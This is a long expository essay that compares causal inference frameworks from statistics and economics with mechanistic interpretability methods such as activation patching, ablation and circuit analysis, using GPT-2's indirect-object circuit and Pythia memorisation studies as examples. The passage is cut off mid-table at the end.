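# What causal inference methodology can and cannot offer mechanistic interpretability

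## Two ways of establishing causes

Causal inference is the part of statistics, economics and epidemiology that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug shortens an illness or a training scheme raises wages. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies which internal components of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Both fields make causal claims, and interpretability researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary from causal inference. But an economist usually works from records of what people did and what happened to them, and cannot repeat the same events with one thing changed, whereas an interpretability researcher studies a computer program and can stop it partway, change a number and run it again.

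### Potential outcomes and confounding

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses the example of a job-training programme to compare the field's main formal frameworks. Each person (the general term is "unit") has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the income that person would have after the programme, and Y(0), the income the same person would have without it. The effect of the programme on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either enrols or does not, so only one of the two outcomes occurs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course. A test at the end can measure the child's score after that course, but not the score the same child would have had after the standard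 one.

Researchers therefore mostly study the average causal effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, rather than effects on individuals. This is their estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to learn, which they define before choosing a method to compute it. Learning an average effect requires less than learning an individual one because information about the two outcomes can come from different people. Those who enrolled provide information about the average of Y(1), and those who did not provide information about the average of Y(0).

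But the two groups may differ to begin with. Suppose the programme adds exactly $2,000 a year to anyone's income, and that motivated people, who tend to earn more anyway, enrol more often. Those who enrol would have earned $28,000 on average without the programme, while those who don't enrol earn $22,000. The records then show averages of $30,000 and $22,000. The programme caused $2,000 of that $8,000 gap, and the other $6,000 would appear even if the programme had no effect. Motivation is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two quantities (here enrolment and income) that makes them move together even if neither affects the other.

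### Identification and estimation

More data would not help with this. Records on a hundred million people would measure the $8,000 gap very precisely, but the gap would still fit two explanations equally well. The programme could be worth $8,000 and the groups comparable, or it could be worth $2,000 and the groups already $6,000 apart at the start. Effect identification means that the available data and stated assumptions fix the value of a causal effect, which they do not do here. Estimation means using a finite sample to get close to a quantity that unlimited data would settle. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes between "what" one can learn from data and "how" one learns it, with the "what" logically first.

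Identification is always relative to a target, a kind of data and a set of assumptions, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) stresses. An estimate can be close to the true effect by luck even when the effect is not identified. Weak assumptions may only confine the effect to a range, and *A general theory of identification* works through a case in which stronger assumptions about how people came to receive treatment narrow that range to a single value. Economists use the word "identification" more loosely. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in the econometrics literature, so "effect identification" is a clearer term here.

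Applied researchers tend to regard identification as the hard part. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a test that scores identification and estimation separately, treats estimation as largely a technical exercise that software can often do. Its example of an identification error is an analyst who picks the right research design but then controls for a variable that the treatment has changed, which biases the answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

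A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison directly. If a coin toss decides who enrols, motivation cannot influence enrolment, the groups have the same potential outcomes on average, and the difference in their average incomes estimates the average effect. When randomisation isn't possible, economists look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determined who was treated. A lottery for places can serve as an instrument, a factor that changes enrolment and affects income only through enrolment. An eligibility cutoff permits a comparison of people just above it with people just below (regression discontinuity), and a scheme that starts in one region but not the next permits a comparison of the two regions' changes over time (difference-in-differences). Designs like these were central to what economists call the credibility revolution. If none is available, a researcher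 can measure the confounders and adjust for them by comparing enrolled and unenrolled people who are equally motivated, then averaging the differences over the population. Adjustment works only if the researcher has measured every confounder and both groups include people with every combination of confounder values. The data alone cannot confirm the first condition, because they contain no record of unmeasured confounders.

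### Structural causal models

A second notation describes the same problem as a set of equations. A structural causal model gives each variable as a function of its direct causes, plus a noise term for everything left out. For the training programme, with L for motivation, A for enrolment and Y for income, the model is a graph of three arrows:

```
      L
     ↙ ↘
    A → Y
```

The corresponding equations are L = f(noise), A = g(L, noise) and Y = h(L, A, noise), each with its own noise. An intervention replaces an equation. To work out what would happen if everybody enrolled, one replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to popularise this approach, writes this operation as do(A = 1). On the graph, the arrow from L to A disappears because motivation no longer affects who enrols.

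The earlier numbers show the difference between observing A = 1 and setting it. Suppose half the population is motivated. Motivated people earn $30,000 without the programme and enrol 80% of the time; the rest earn $20,000 and enrol 20% of the time. Those who enrol are mostly motivated and average $30,000 after the programme, while those who do not are mostly unmotivated and average $22,000. Under do(A = 1), the whole population enrols and averages $27,000. Under do(A = 0), nobody enrols and the average is $25,000, so the programme's true effect is $2,000. Adjusting for motivation gives the same answer from the observed records, because within each motivation group, people who enrol earn $2,000 more on average than those who do not.

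All this assumes that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged, an assumption known as autonomy. Wang, Richardson and Robins note that it can fail in practice. Giving people a treatment may change their behaviour, or how they report the outcome, in ways the equation for Y did not include.

The equations also distinguish an intervention from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same unit if one thing had been different. Wang, Richardson and Robins borrow a textbook example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin toss. You guess heads, the coin lands tails, and you lose. As a policy, guessing heads has the same expected payoff as guessing tails, but on this toss guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Calculating that counterfactual payoff requires holding the noise (the coin) at its actual value and rerunning the equations. This is usually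 impossible with people, and even a randomised trial does not reveal how one person's two potential outcomes are related.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network is also a system of equations, but one in which every equation is known. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. One example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test subject. It passes these vectors through 12 layers. An activation is any value or vector that the network computes internally.

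Each layer has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 in the model, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point, then writes a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Separate groups of the head's parameters determine the weights and what the head writes.

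Components pass results to one another through the residual stream, a running total at each position that starts as the token's vector plus a code for its place in the sentence. Each attention layer and each MLP reads the total and adds its output to it. If x enters an attention layer whose heads compute h₁(x) to h₁₂(x), then x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x) comes out. A single head's contribution is thus one term in a sum, which a researcher can delete or swap. Information can also bypass any head, because the layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token. Heads and MLPs are built into the architecture, but researchers can also define their own components, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a trained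 model that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features from a large dictionary.

### Patching and ablation

The standard test case for these methods comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. They measured the outcome as the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

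Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input, and measuring the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean sentence and store the activations.
2. Run a corrupted sentence and record the output. In their IOI experiments the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer flips to "John".
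3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one component, say a single attention head, with its stored clean value.

They then express the result as a fraction of the distance between the first two runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference, always Mary minus John. If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the head has restored half of the gap. A researcher repeats this for all 144 heads and looks for the large values. Instead of swapping a name, one can also corrupt the sentence by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens.

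The swap can run in either direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "denoising" for patching a clean value into a corrupted run and "noising" for patching a corrupted value into a clean run. Noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance.

Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether, so something has to replace it. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant background, so they used the head's average activation instead. Averaging over IOI sentences would keep anything those sentences share, including the repetition of one name, which is most of what the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names (for example, "When Mary and John went to the store,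 Anne gave a drink to"), which keeps the grammar and drops the repetition. They computed a separate average for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for one by working backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a finer version of activation patching. It replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, and leaves what the other heads receive unchanged.

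Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect along that direct route. From the last position, they attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a test of copying, the name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them Name Mover Heads. They then used path patching to investigate why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, whose output steers the Name Movers away from "John". The S-Inhibition Heads do this partly through the name itself but more through its position. The position signal comes from earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Some of these, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend directly to the first "John". Others, the Induction Heads, locate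 it through the word that follows it, with the help of Previous Token Heads.

Together, the heads list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Two more classes fit this procedure less neatly. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer, possibly to avoid a high loss when the model is wrong. The researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads when they removed all three Name Mover Heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that do not normally move the name had taken over. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

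Wang and colleagues tested their circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. With every other head ablated, the circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is 87% of the performance. But faithfulness is a weak test when a model has redundant parts. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either one suffices, an account that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. The researchers therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still agreed. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst set to remove, the disagreement reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.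 A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did at least as well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1, but failed the completeness test more easily.

A successful prediction supports the account. If the model relies on repetition to rule a name out, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When an extra sentence mentioned the indirect object again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. However, the circuit covers only attention. The researchers left the MLPs intact throughout, and the model cannot do the task at all if every MLP after the first is removed.

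### From patients to attention heads

Path patching generalises causal mediation analysis, an older technique that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable (the indirect effect) and how much does not (the direct effect). Modern work on separating these effects began in epidemiology with a largely negative result. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that the usual method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can be biased. It also showed that randomising the exposure does not separate the two effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each participant spends one period exposed and another unexposed.

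Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used structural equations to state the problem in a general form. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The maker would like to remove the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. The relevant quantity is how patients would do on the drug if each took as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not measure this, because people take different amounts. Pearl derived conditions under which the quantity can be identified from data, but conceded that measuring it directly would require testing the same patients twice.

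James Robins has remained uneasy about it. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser call Pearl's identification result "pathbreaking" but object that the quantity it identifies corresponds to no experiment on the treatment and the intermediate variable. To learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, one must withhold the drug, and it is then too late to observe how the same patient would have fared with the drug and that dose of aspirin. They call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals because each combines an outcome from one course of events with an aspirin dose from another. Pearl's formula needs an assumption about how the two courses of events are related, which no trial that randomises drug and aspirin can check.

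The objection loses its force for a language model. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating the network as the causal graph, the input text as the treatment, and individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they ran the nurse sentence with that neuron set to the value it takes in the man sentence. This is activation patching, and it corresponds to giving a patient the aspirin dose they would have taken under a different treatment. On a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect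 as changing all of them.

Vig and colleagues pointed out that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise here, since they could produce the model's output under any intervention they could think of. Holland had left room for such a case. Someone who flicks a light switch can reasonably claim to know both potential outcomes, provided that the response does not depend on when they try it and the first trial does not affect the second. These assumptions are very strong for children and patients, but a network with fixed weights meets them by construction, because the same input produces the same activations whenever it is run and a patched run does not affect later runs.

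Economists and epidemiologists developed their methods for cases where they could not run experiments, whereas interpretability researchers can run almost any experiment but have difficulty interpreting the results. For example, the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small have some of the largest effects along the direct path to the output, yet removing all three reduces the model's performance by only 5%. Both measurements are correct, and neither required a control group or an adjustment for confounders, but researchers still have to decide which one answers the question of how much those heads matter.

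## What full access to a network makes unnecessary

An economist who estimates the effect of a training programme from records has to make several assumptions about how people came to enrol and how the programme works. A researcher who patches a network with fixed weights can drop most of these assumptions, because the experiment either satisfies them or makes them irrelevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats such a network as a structural causal model whose only outside variable is the input. The model's equations determine every activation and the output once the input and intervention are given. The only randomness comes from how the researcher samples inputs and interventions.

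### The assumptions one by one

Consistency connects the records to the potential outcomes by requiring that the observed outcome of anyone who received treatment a is Y(a). This presumes that the treatment has only one version. Wang, Richardson and Robins mention obesity as a classic case where consistency fails. People reach a body mass index above 30 in different ways, which may affect the heart differently, so "the effect of obesity" has no single meaning.

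An activation patch is more definite, since it writes a particular list of numbers at a particular point in the computation. A researcher can also test for consistency by overwriting an activation with the value it already had. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions to a language model can backfire, includes this check, and the output probability stayed exactly the same. A difference would have meant a bug in the code. (A well-specified edit can still put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, which is a separate problem.)

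The no-interference assumption is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines violate it, because my risk of infection depends partly on whether my neighbours are vaccinated. Separate runs of a network satisfy it when the units are prompts. If a researcher treats attention heads as the units, though, interference is widespread. In GPT-2 small, the effect of removing one Name Mover Head depends on which other heads are still in place, because backup heads can take over.

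Exchangeability, also known as ignorability, means the absence of unmeasured confounding. Randomisation achieves it on average, but any single trial can still end up with somewhat unequal groups. Patching avoids this imbalance because the same prompt serves as both the treated and the untreated case. The two runs differ only in the patched activation and whatever it changes downstream. This leaves no hidden confounder, so there is no need for tools such as E-values, which measure how strong one would have to be to explain away a result.

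Adjustment also needs positivity, the condition that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. A researcher who patches activations can write any value into any run, which guarantees positivity. In unpatched runs, positivity fails completely once the prompt is held constant, because a given prompt always produces the same activations.

Autonomy, the assumption that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged, also holds by construction. Overwriting the output of layer 5 does not alter the weights of layer 6, so layer 6 applies the same function to a different input.

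The cross-world assumption of mediation analysis is the hardest to defend in studies of people. In Pearl's aspirin example, it requires that the aspirin dose a patient would take without the drug is independent of how that patient would fare with the drug and any given dose of aspirin. Wang, Richardson and Robins count the constraints that such assumptions add. In a model with one covariate, one treatment and one outcome, all binary, describing every possible joint distribution of the potential outcomes takes 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces this to 123, and assuming independent error terms, as Pearl's approach does, reduces it to 19. Most of the 104 extra constraints are cross-world assumptions, and none is needed to identify the average effect.

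This assumption often fails inside a network. Across a set of prompts, the value an activation takes in one run is often related to how the output responds in another, because both depend on the same text. But the assumption is only needed to infer the combined quantity from separate groups of people. A researcher with full access to the network can store the activation from one run, write it into the other, and measure the result for each pair of prompts.

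### Methods with no work to do

Economists' research designs are substitutes for setting the treatment directly, which a researcher with full access to a network can do. The researcher therefore does not need an instrument such as a lottery, or the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the lottery affects the outcome only through the treatment. Economists usually have to defend that assumption from background knowledge. Difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity rely on a comparison with another region or with people across a cutoff, but a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the change.

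Propensity scores have no role. A propensity score is the probability that someone with given characteristics receives the treatment, and researchers use it to match or reweight the treated and untreated groups. The researcher chooses that probability in patched runs, while in unpatched runs it is always 0 or 1 given the prompt, and matching and reweighting don't work at those values.

A very small network shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two internal activations, H and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = 2B. H has no connection to the output.

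| Run | X | H | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Ordinary | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| H patched to −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| B patched to −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a researcher has only the ordinary runs. Regressing Y on H gives a slope of 2 with a perfect fit, since Y is always twice H. Adjusting for B would require runs with different values of H and the same value of B, and there are none. If the regression includes both variables, Y = aH + bB fits perfectly whenever a + b = 2. The data are therefore equally compatible with only H having an effect (a = 2, b = 0), only B having an effect (a = 0, b = 2), or H having an effect of 50 and B an effect of −48. More ordinary runs wouldn't help, because they would only repeat the top two rows of the table.

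A single patch is enough to measure H's effect on Y. With X = +1, changing H to −1 leaves Y at +2, so the effect is 0. Changing B to −1 instead moves Y from +2 to −2, which gives the slope of 2 that the regression estimated for H.

Because such experiments are so easy, finding an effect is not very informative alone. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream and so reproduces the architecture the researcher already knew.

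### Pearl's ladder and the dispute over counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that one class of causal claims remains out of reach even with this much access. They sort interpretability claims using Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request:

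- **Association.** A researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused, and asks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. Success shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal.
- **Intervention.** The researcher replaces the layer's activations with a fixed value and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. A difference shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).
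- **Counterfactual.** The researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the activations would have caused a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims, about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention, are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Something like this is true for people, because the standard way to calculate a counterfactual starts by recovering the values of the outside variables. In medicine, these include everything unrecorded about the patient. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the same calculation.

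An intervention on a network is usually "unobserved" only because nobody has run it yet. The outside variables are the prompt and, if the model picks its words at random, the random seed. The researcher has the prompt and can fix the seed, so they can verify the counterfactual by loading the same prompt, overwriting the activation and running the model again. This matches Joshi and colleagues' formal definition, in which everything external stays the same.

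Their own examples show this. They class the necessity of a component as a counterfactual claim about whether ablating it would have changed the output for a specific input. One ablation run answers that. The jailbreak question is harder because the edit isn't specified, so the researcher has to find a suitable one. The search may be long, but the researcher can check each candidate with a single run.

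The distinction between the two upper rungs still matters when researchers report averages. Suppose a patch turns compliance into refusal on 60 of 100 prompts and refusal into compliance on the other 40. The refusal rate rises by 20 percentage points, just as it would if the patch turned compliance into refusal on 20 prompts and left the other 80 unchanged. A clinical trial might be unable to tell these cases apart, but a researcher studying a network can do so by keeping the result for each prompt. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. It always does for an edit to a named activation on a given prompt, with the input and seed held constant.

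Their argument is stronger when the counterfactual concerns a concept. For example, a researcher might ask whether a model would have refused if it had been more honest. No activation is labelled "honesty", so the researcher has to choose something to represent it, such as a direction in activation space, and add a multiple of that direction during the run. The output then shows the effect of adding that direction, but not whether the direction corresponds to honesty. The direction might combine honesty with formality or caution, and rerunning the model with the same edit won't show whether it does.

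Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respect. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them. Someone has to provide supervision in the form of examples where only one changes. Their claim is therefore right about concepts but too broad, because it also covers edits that anyone with the weights can test.

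Bleher uses the word "counterfactual" in a different sense. Bleher changes the input until the chosen neurons become less active and lets the unchanged network compute everything else. Bleher does this rather than overwrite activations because setting neurons to zero creates combinations of activations that no input produces. In the small network above, only X = −1 gives H = −1, so this procedure also changes B, and Y falls from +2 to −2. Patching H gave an effect of 0. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Bleher wants to find groups of neurons that represent the same feature, and H and B do carry the same information. Someone who used this procedure to find what H contributes to the output would face the original confounding, because B changes along with H.

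### Where the observational problems return

Everything so far depends on intervening, which some common methods do not do. A probe, for example, is a small model trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. It only reads the activations. In the small network, a probe on H would predict the sign of Y with 100% accuracy even though H has no effect on Y. Joshi and colleagues describe how the same could happen with refusal. An earlier layer could encode a different concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. That concept would be a confounder in the ordinary sense, and high probe accuracy cannot rule it out. A researcher with access to the weights can then patch the activations to test whether they affect the output.

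Researchers who can use a model only through a company's text interface cannot read or change its internals. They can still randomise the wording of prompts, so they can run proper experiments on how inputs affect replies. But any account of the internals has to rest on the model's behaviour, or on experiments with an open model and the assumption that the two work alike.

Training presents a different obstacle. A researcher can in principle retrain a model without a certain document, but for a large model a single answer could take months of computing. Two studies by Pietro Lesci and co-authors use economists' methods for this reason.

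#### Memorisation and difference-in-differences

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) asked how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict it. The treatment is training on the passage, and the outcome is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole passage. The missing quantity is how well the same model would have predicted the passage without that training. Earlier researchers had trained many models with and without particular examples. This is expensive, and it averages over different starting weights and data orders, so it measures how much an architecture tends to memorise rather than how much one specific model did.

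A passage the model never trained on still becomes easier to predict during training, because the model gets better at text in general. Lesci and colleagues therefore subtracted the improvement on a held-out validation set:

(trained after − trained before) − (validation after − validation before)

If the log-likelihood of the trained passages rises by 5 and that of the validation passages by 3, the estimated memorisation is 2. This estimate assumes that if the model had not trained on the trained passages, their log-likelihood would have risen by the same amount as that of the validation passages (parallel trends), and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens (no anticipation).

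They applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data in order, along with regular snapshots of the weights. The researchers sampled about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 validation passages and evaluated them at 96 points during the first pass through the data. Because snapshots were available only every 1,000 steps, the researchers treated all the passages in each interval as if the model had seen them together.

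Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of training on a passage was stronger early in training and broadly followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. But by the end of the first pass, the models had forgotten many of the earlier passages, and the most recent ones had left the strongest traces. Lesci and colleagues suggest putting in earlier batches any material that a model should use but not memorise. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model.

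These assumptions are easier to accept here than in most economic applications. The developers shuffled the data, so each passage appeared at a random point in training, whereas regions rarely adopt a policy at random. A model also cannot react in advance to text it has not seen, although near-copies of a passage earlier in the data could have a similar effect. The researchers used the versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text to reduce the risk that repetition would create false patterns. The comparison with validation text needs more care, since developers sometimes process training and validation text differently. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between the two, but not for a gap that would have changed over time even without training on the passages.

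#### Tokenisation and regression discontinuity

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of token vocabulary, which developers make before training. This choice determines, for instance, whether the model sees "hello" as one token or as "he" followed by "llo". An ideal model would give the characters the same probability either way. Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary is misleading, because common words are more likely to get their own token and are also easier to predict.

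The way developers build vocabularies provides a natural experiment. A widely used algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers set beforehand, such as 32,000 tokens. Running it longer shows which tokens would have come next. Tokens that just made the cutoff should resemble those that just missed it, so a jump in the model's predictions at the cutoff can be attributed to being in the vocabulary.

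The developers of open models, including Pythia, do not usually publish which tokens narrowly missed the cutoff, so having the weights does not mean having full access to how a model was made. Lesci and colleagues therefore trained their own models and compared tokens within a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. The difference of 2.88 means that inclusion made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

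The gap shrank sharply in the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew again, even as the model improved overall. The estimate barely changed with the window size once there were at least 1,000 tokens on each side of the cutoff, but it was unstable with fewer than 500. As with any regression discontinuity, the estimate applies only near the cutoff, and very common words could behave differently. Lesci and colleagues think it also holds further from the cutoff, because the trend on either side was almost flat. Retraining a few small models without certain tokens would be a direct test, but doing this for every token would be impractical.

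### When even sampling is unnecessary

Interpretability researchers normally test a patch on a sample of prompts, so their estimates of its effect have sampling error. The small network with H and B has only two possible inputs, so running both gives the exact average effect of any patch, and no confidence interval is needed. Researchers can also run every input through some real networks trained on small mathematical tasks.

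Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers ran all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the average accuracy of 99.92% is exact rather than an estimate. This took around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model, and the number of operations rises steeply with longer inputs.

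The researchers then asked whether understanding the network could make the proof shorter. The single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Using the structure of these networks, they showed that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough to establish a guarantee for all the others. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This proof needed about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than before, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

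Proofs that used even more of the explanation reduced the computation by up to a further factor of 16, but the best guarantee among the main variants fell to about 70%, and some gave a bound too close to zero to be useful. The bounds were weak because the explanation left out small parts of the computation. These barely affected the output in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, as if a researcher had ablated them with whichever values do the most damage. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors grow quickly as they pass from one component to the next, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the real errors don't.

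A complete enumeration also explains nothing by itself. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which studies networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, points out that trying every input gives a perfect bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of how it works. The paper therefore tests an explanation by whether it gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, and its account of these networks improved on earlier ones by that measure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises a similar objection to earlier work that enumerated the inputs of a network trained on clock-style arithmetic, and adds that enumeration becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

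Later work has extended these guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits in vision models. Each circuit is guaranteed to agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, or across a range of patched values, which testing a finite set of images could not establish. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features across several layers. The derivation carries an error bound from each layer to the next, multiplying it by the most that layer can amplify a difference in its input. Unless those multipliers are small, the bound will loosen with depth, much as it did for Gross and colleagues.

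Giving up strict proof makes the problem easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, using less computation than running it on random inputs. The method applies to wide networks with random weights. Matching random sampling in very deep or narrow networks is still an open problem, and trained networks are harder because their weights contain learned structure. Finding that structure will probably require access to the training process as well as the finished weights.

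## Estimands: which effect a patching experiment measures

A researcher with full access to a network can measure almost any effect, but still has to choose which one to measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads by how much each one helps with the IOI task. Head L9H6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from 0) ranked second when they copied its clean output into a corrupted run. It ranked 142nd when they copied its corrupted output into the clean run, using the same prompts, because that change improved the model's answers. Both measurements are correct, because "the importance of this head" can refer to several different quantities.

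### The parts of an estimand

Following statistical practice, Asiaee defines each patching score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one example, a researcher swaps each internal coordinate with probability p. At p = 0.1, the score measures how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance, and at p = 0.5, under severe disturbance. Changing p therefore changes which effect the score measures, regardless of sample size.

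For a patching experiment, a complete estimand has six parts:

- **Component.** The activation that the researcher changes, such as one head at every token position, the same head at the last position only, or a group of heads.
- **Replacement value.** The component's value on another prompt, its average over many prompts, or zero.
- **Background run.** The run into which the researcher writes the replacement, and which supplies everything else the model computes.
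- **Outcome metric.** For example, the logit difference or the probability of the right answer.
- **Prompt population.** The prompts, or pairs of prompts, that the claim covers.
- **Summary.** The mean over prompts, the median, the share of prompts on which the answer flips, and so on.

Two studies can agree on most of the choices that define an estimand and still report different numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual corrupted prompts instead, patched whole heads at every position, and found a gap of 1.44 for the same 26 heads.

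The estimand also depends on how the results are summarized. Asiaee's version of the patching score sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a head that makes the output worse gets the same score as a head that does nothing. A mean can also be unrepresentative of most prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the effect of restoring the head had a standard deviation across prompts larger than its mean.

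Changing the background run moved L9H6 from 2nd place to 142nd. The background run is easy to overlook because noising and denoising use the same head and the same two prompts.

### Four runs and three effects

Let a be the clean input, a' the corrupted input and M the component. M(a) is the component's value on the clean input, and Y(a', M(a)) is the outcome when the model runs on the corrupted input with the component set to its clean value. Two prompts and two values of M give four possible runs:

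| Input to the model | M at its corrupted value | M at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Clean | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) |

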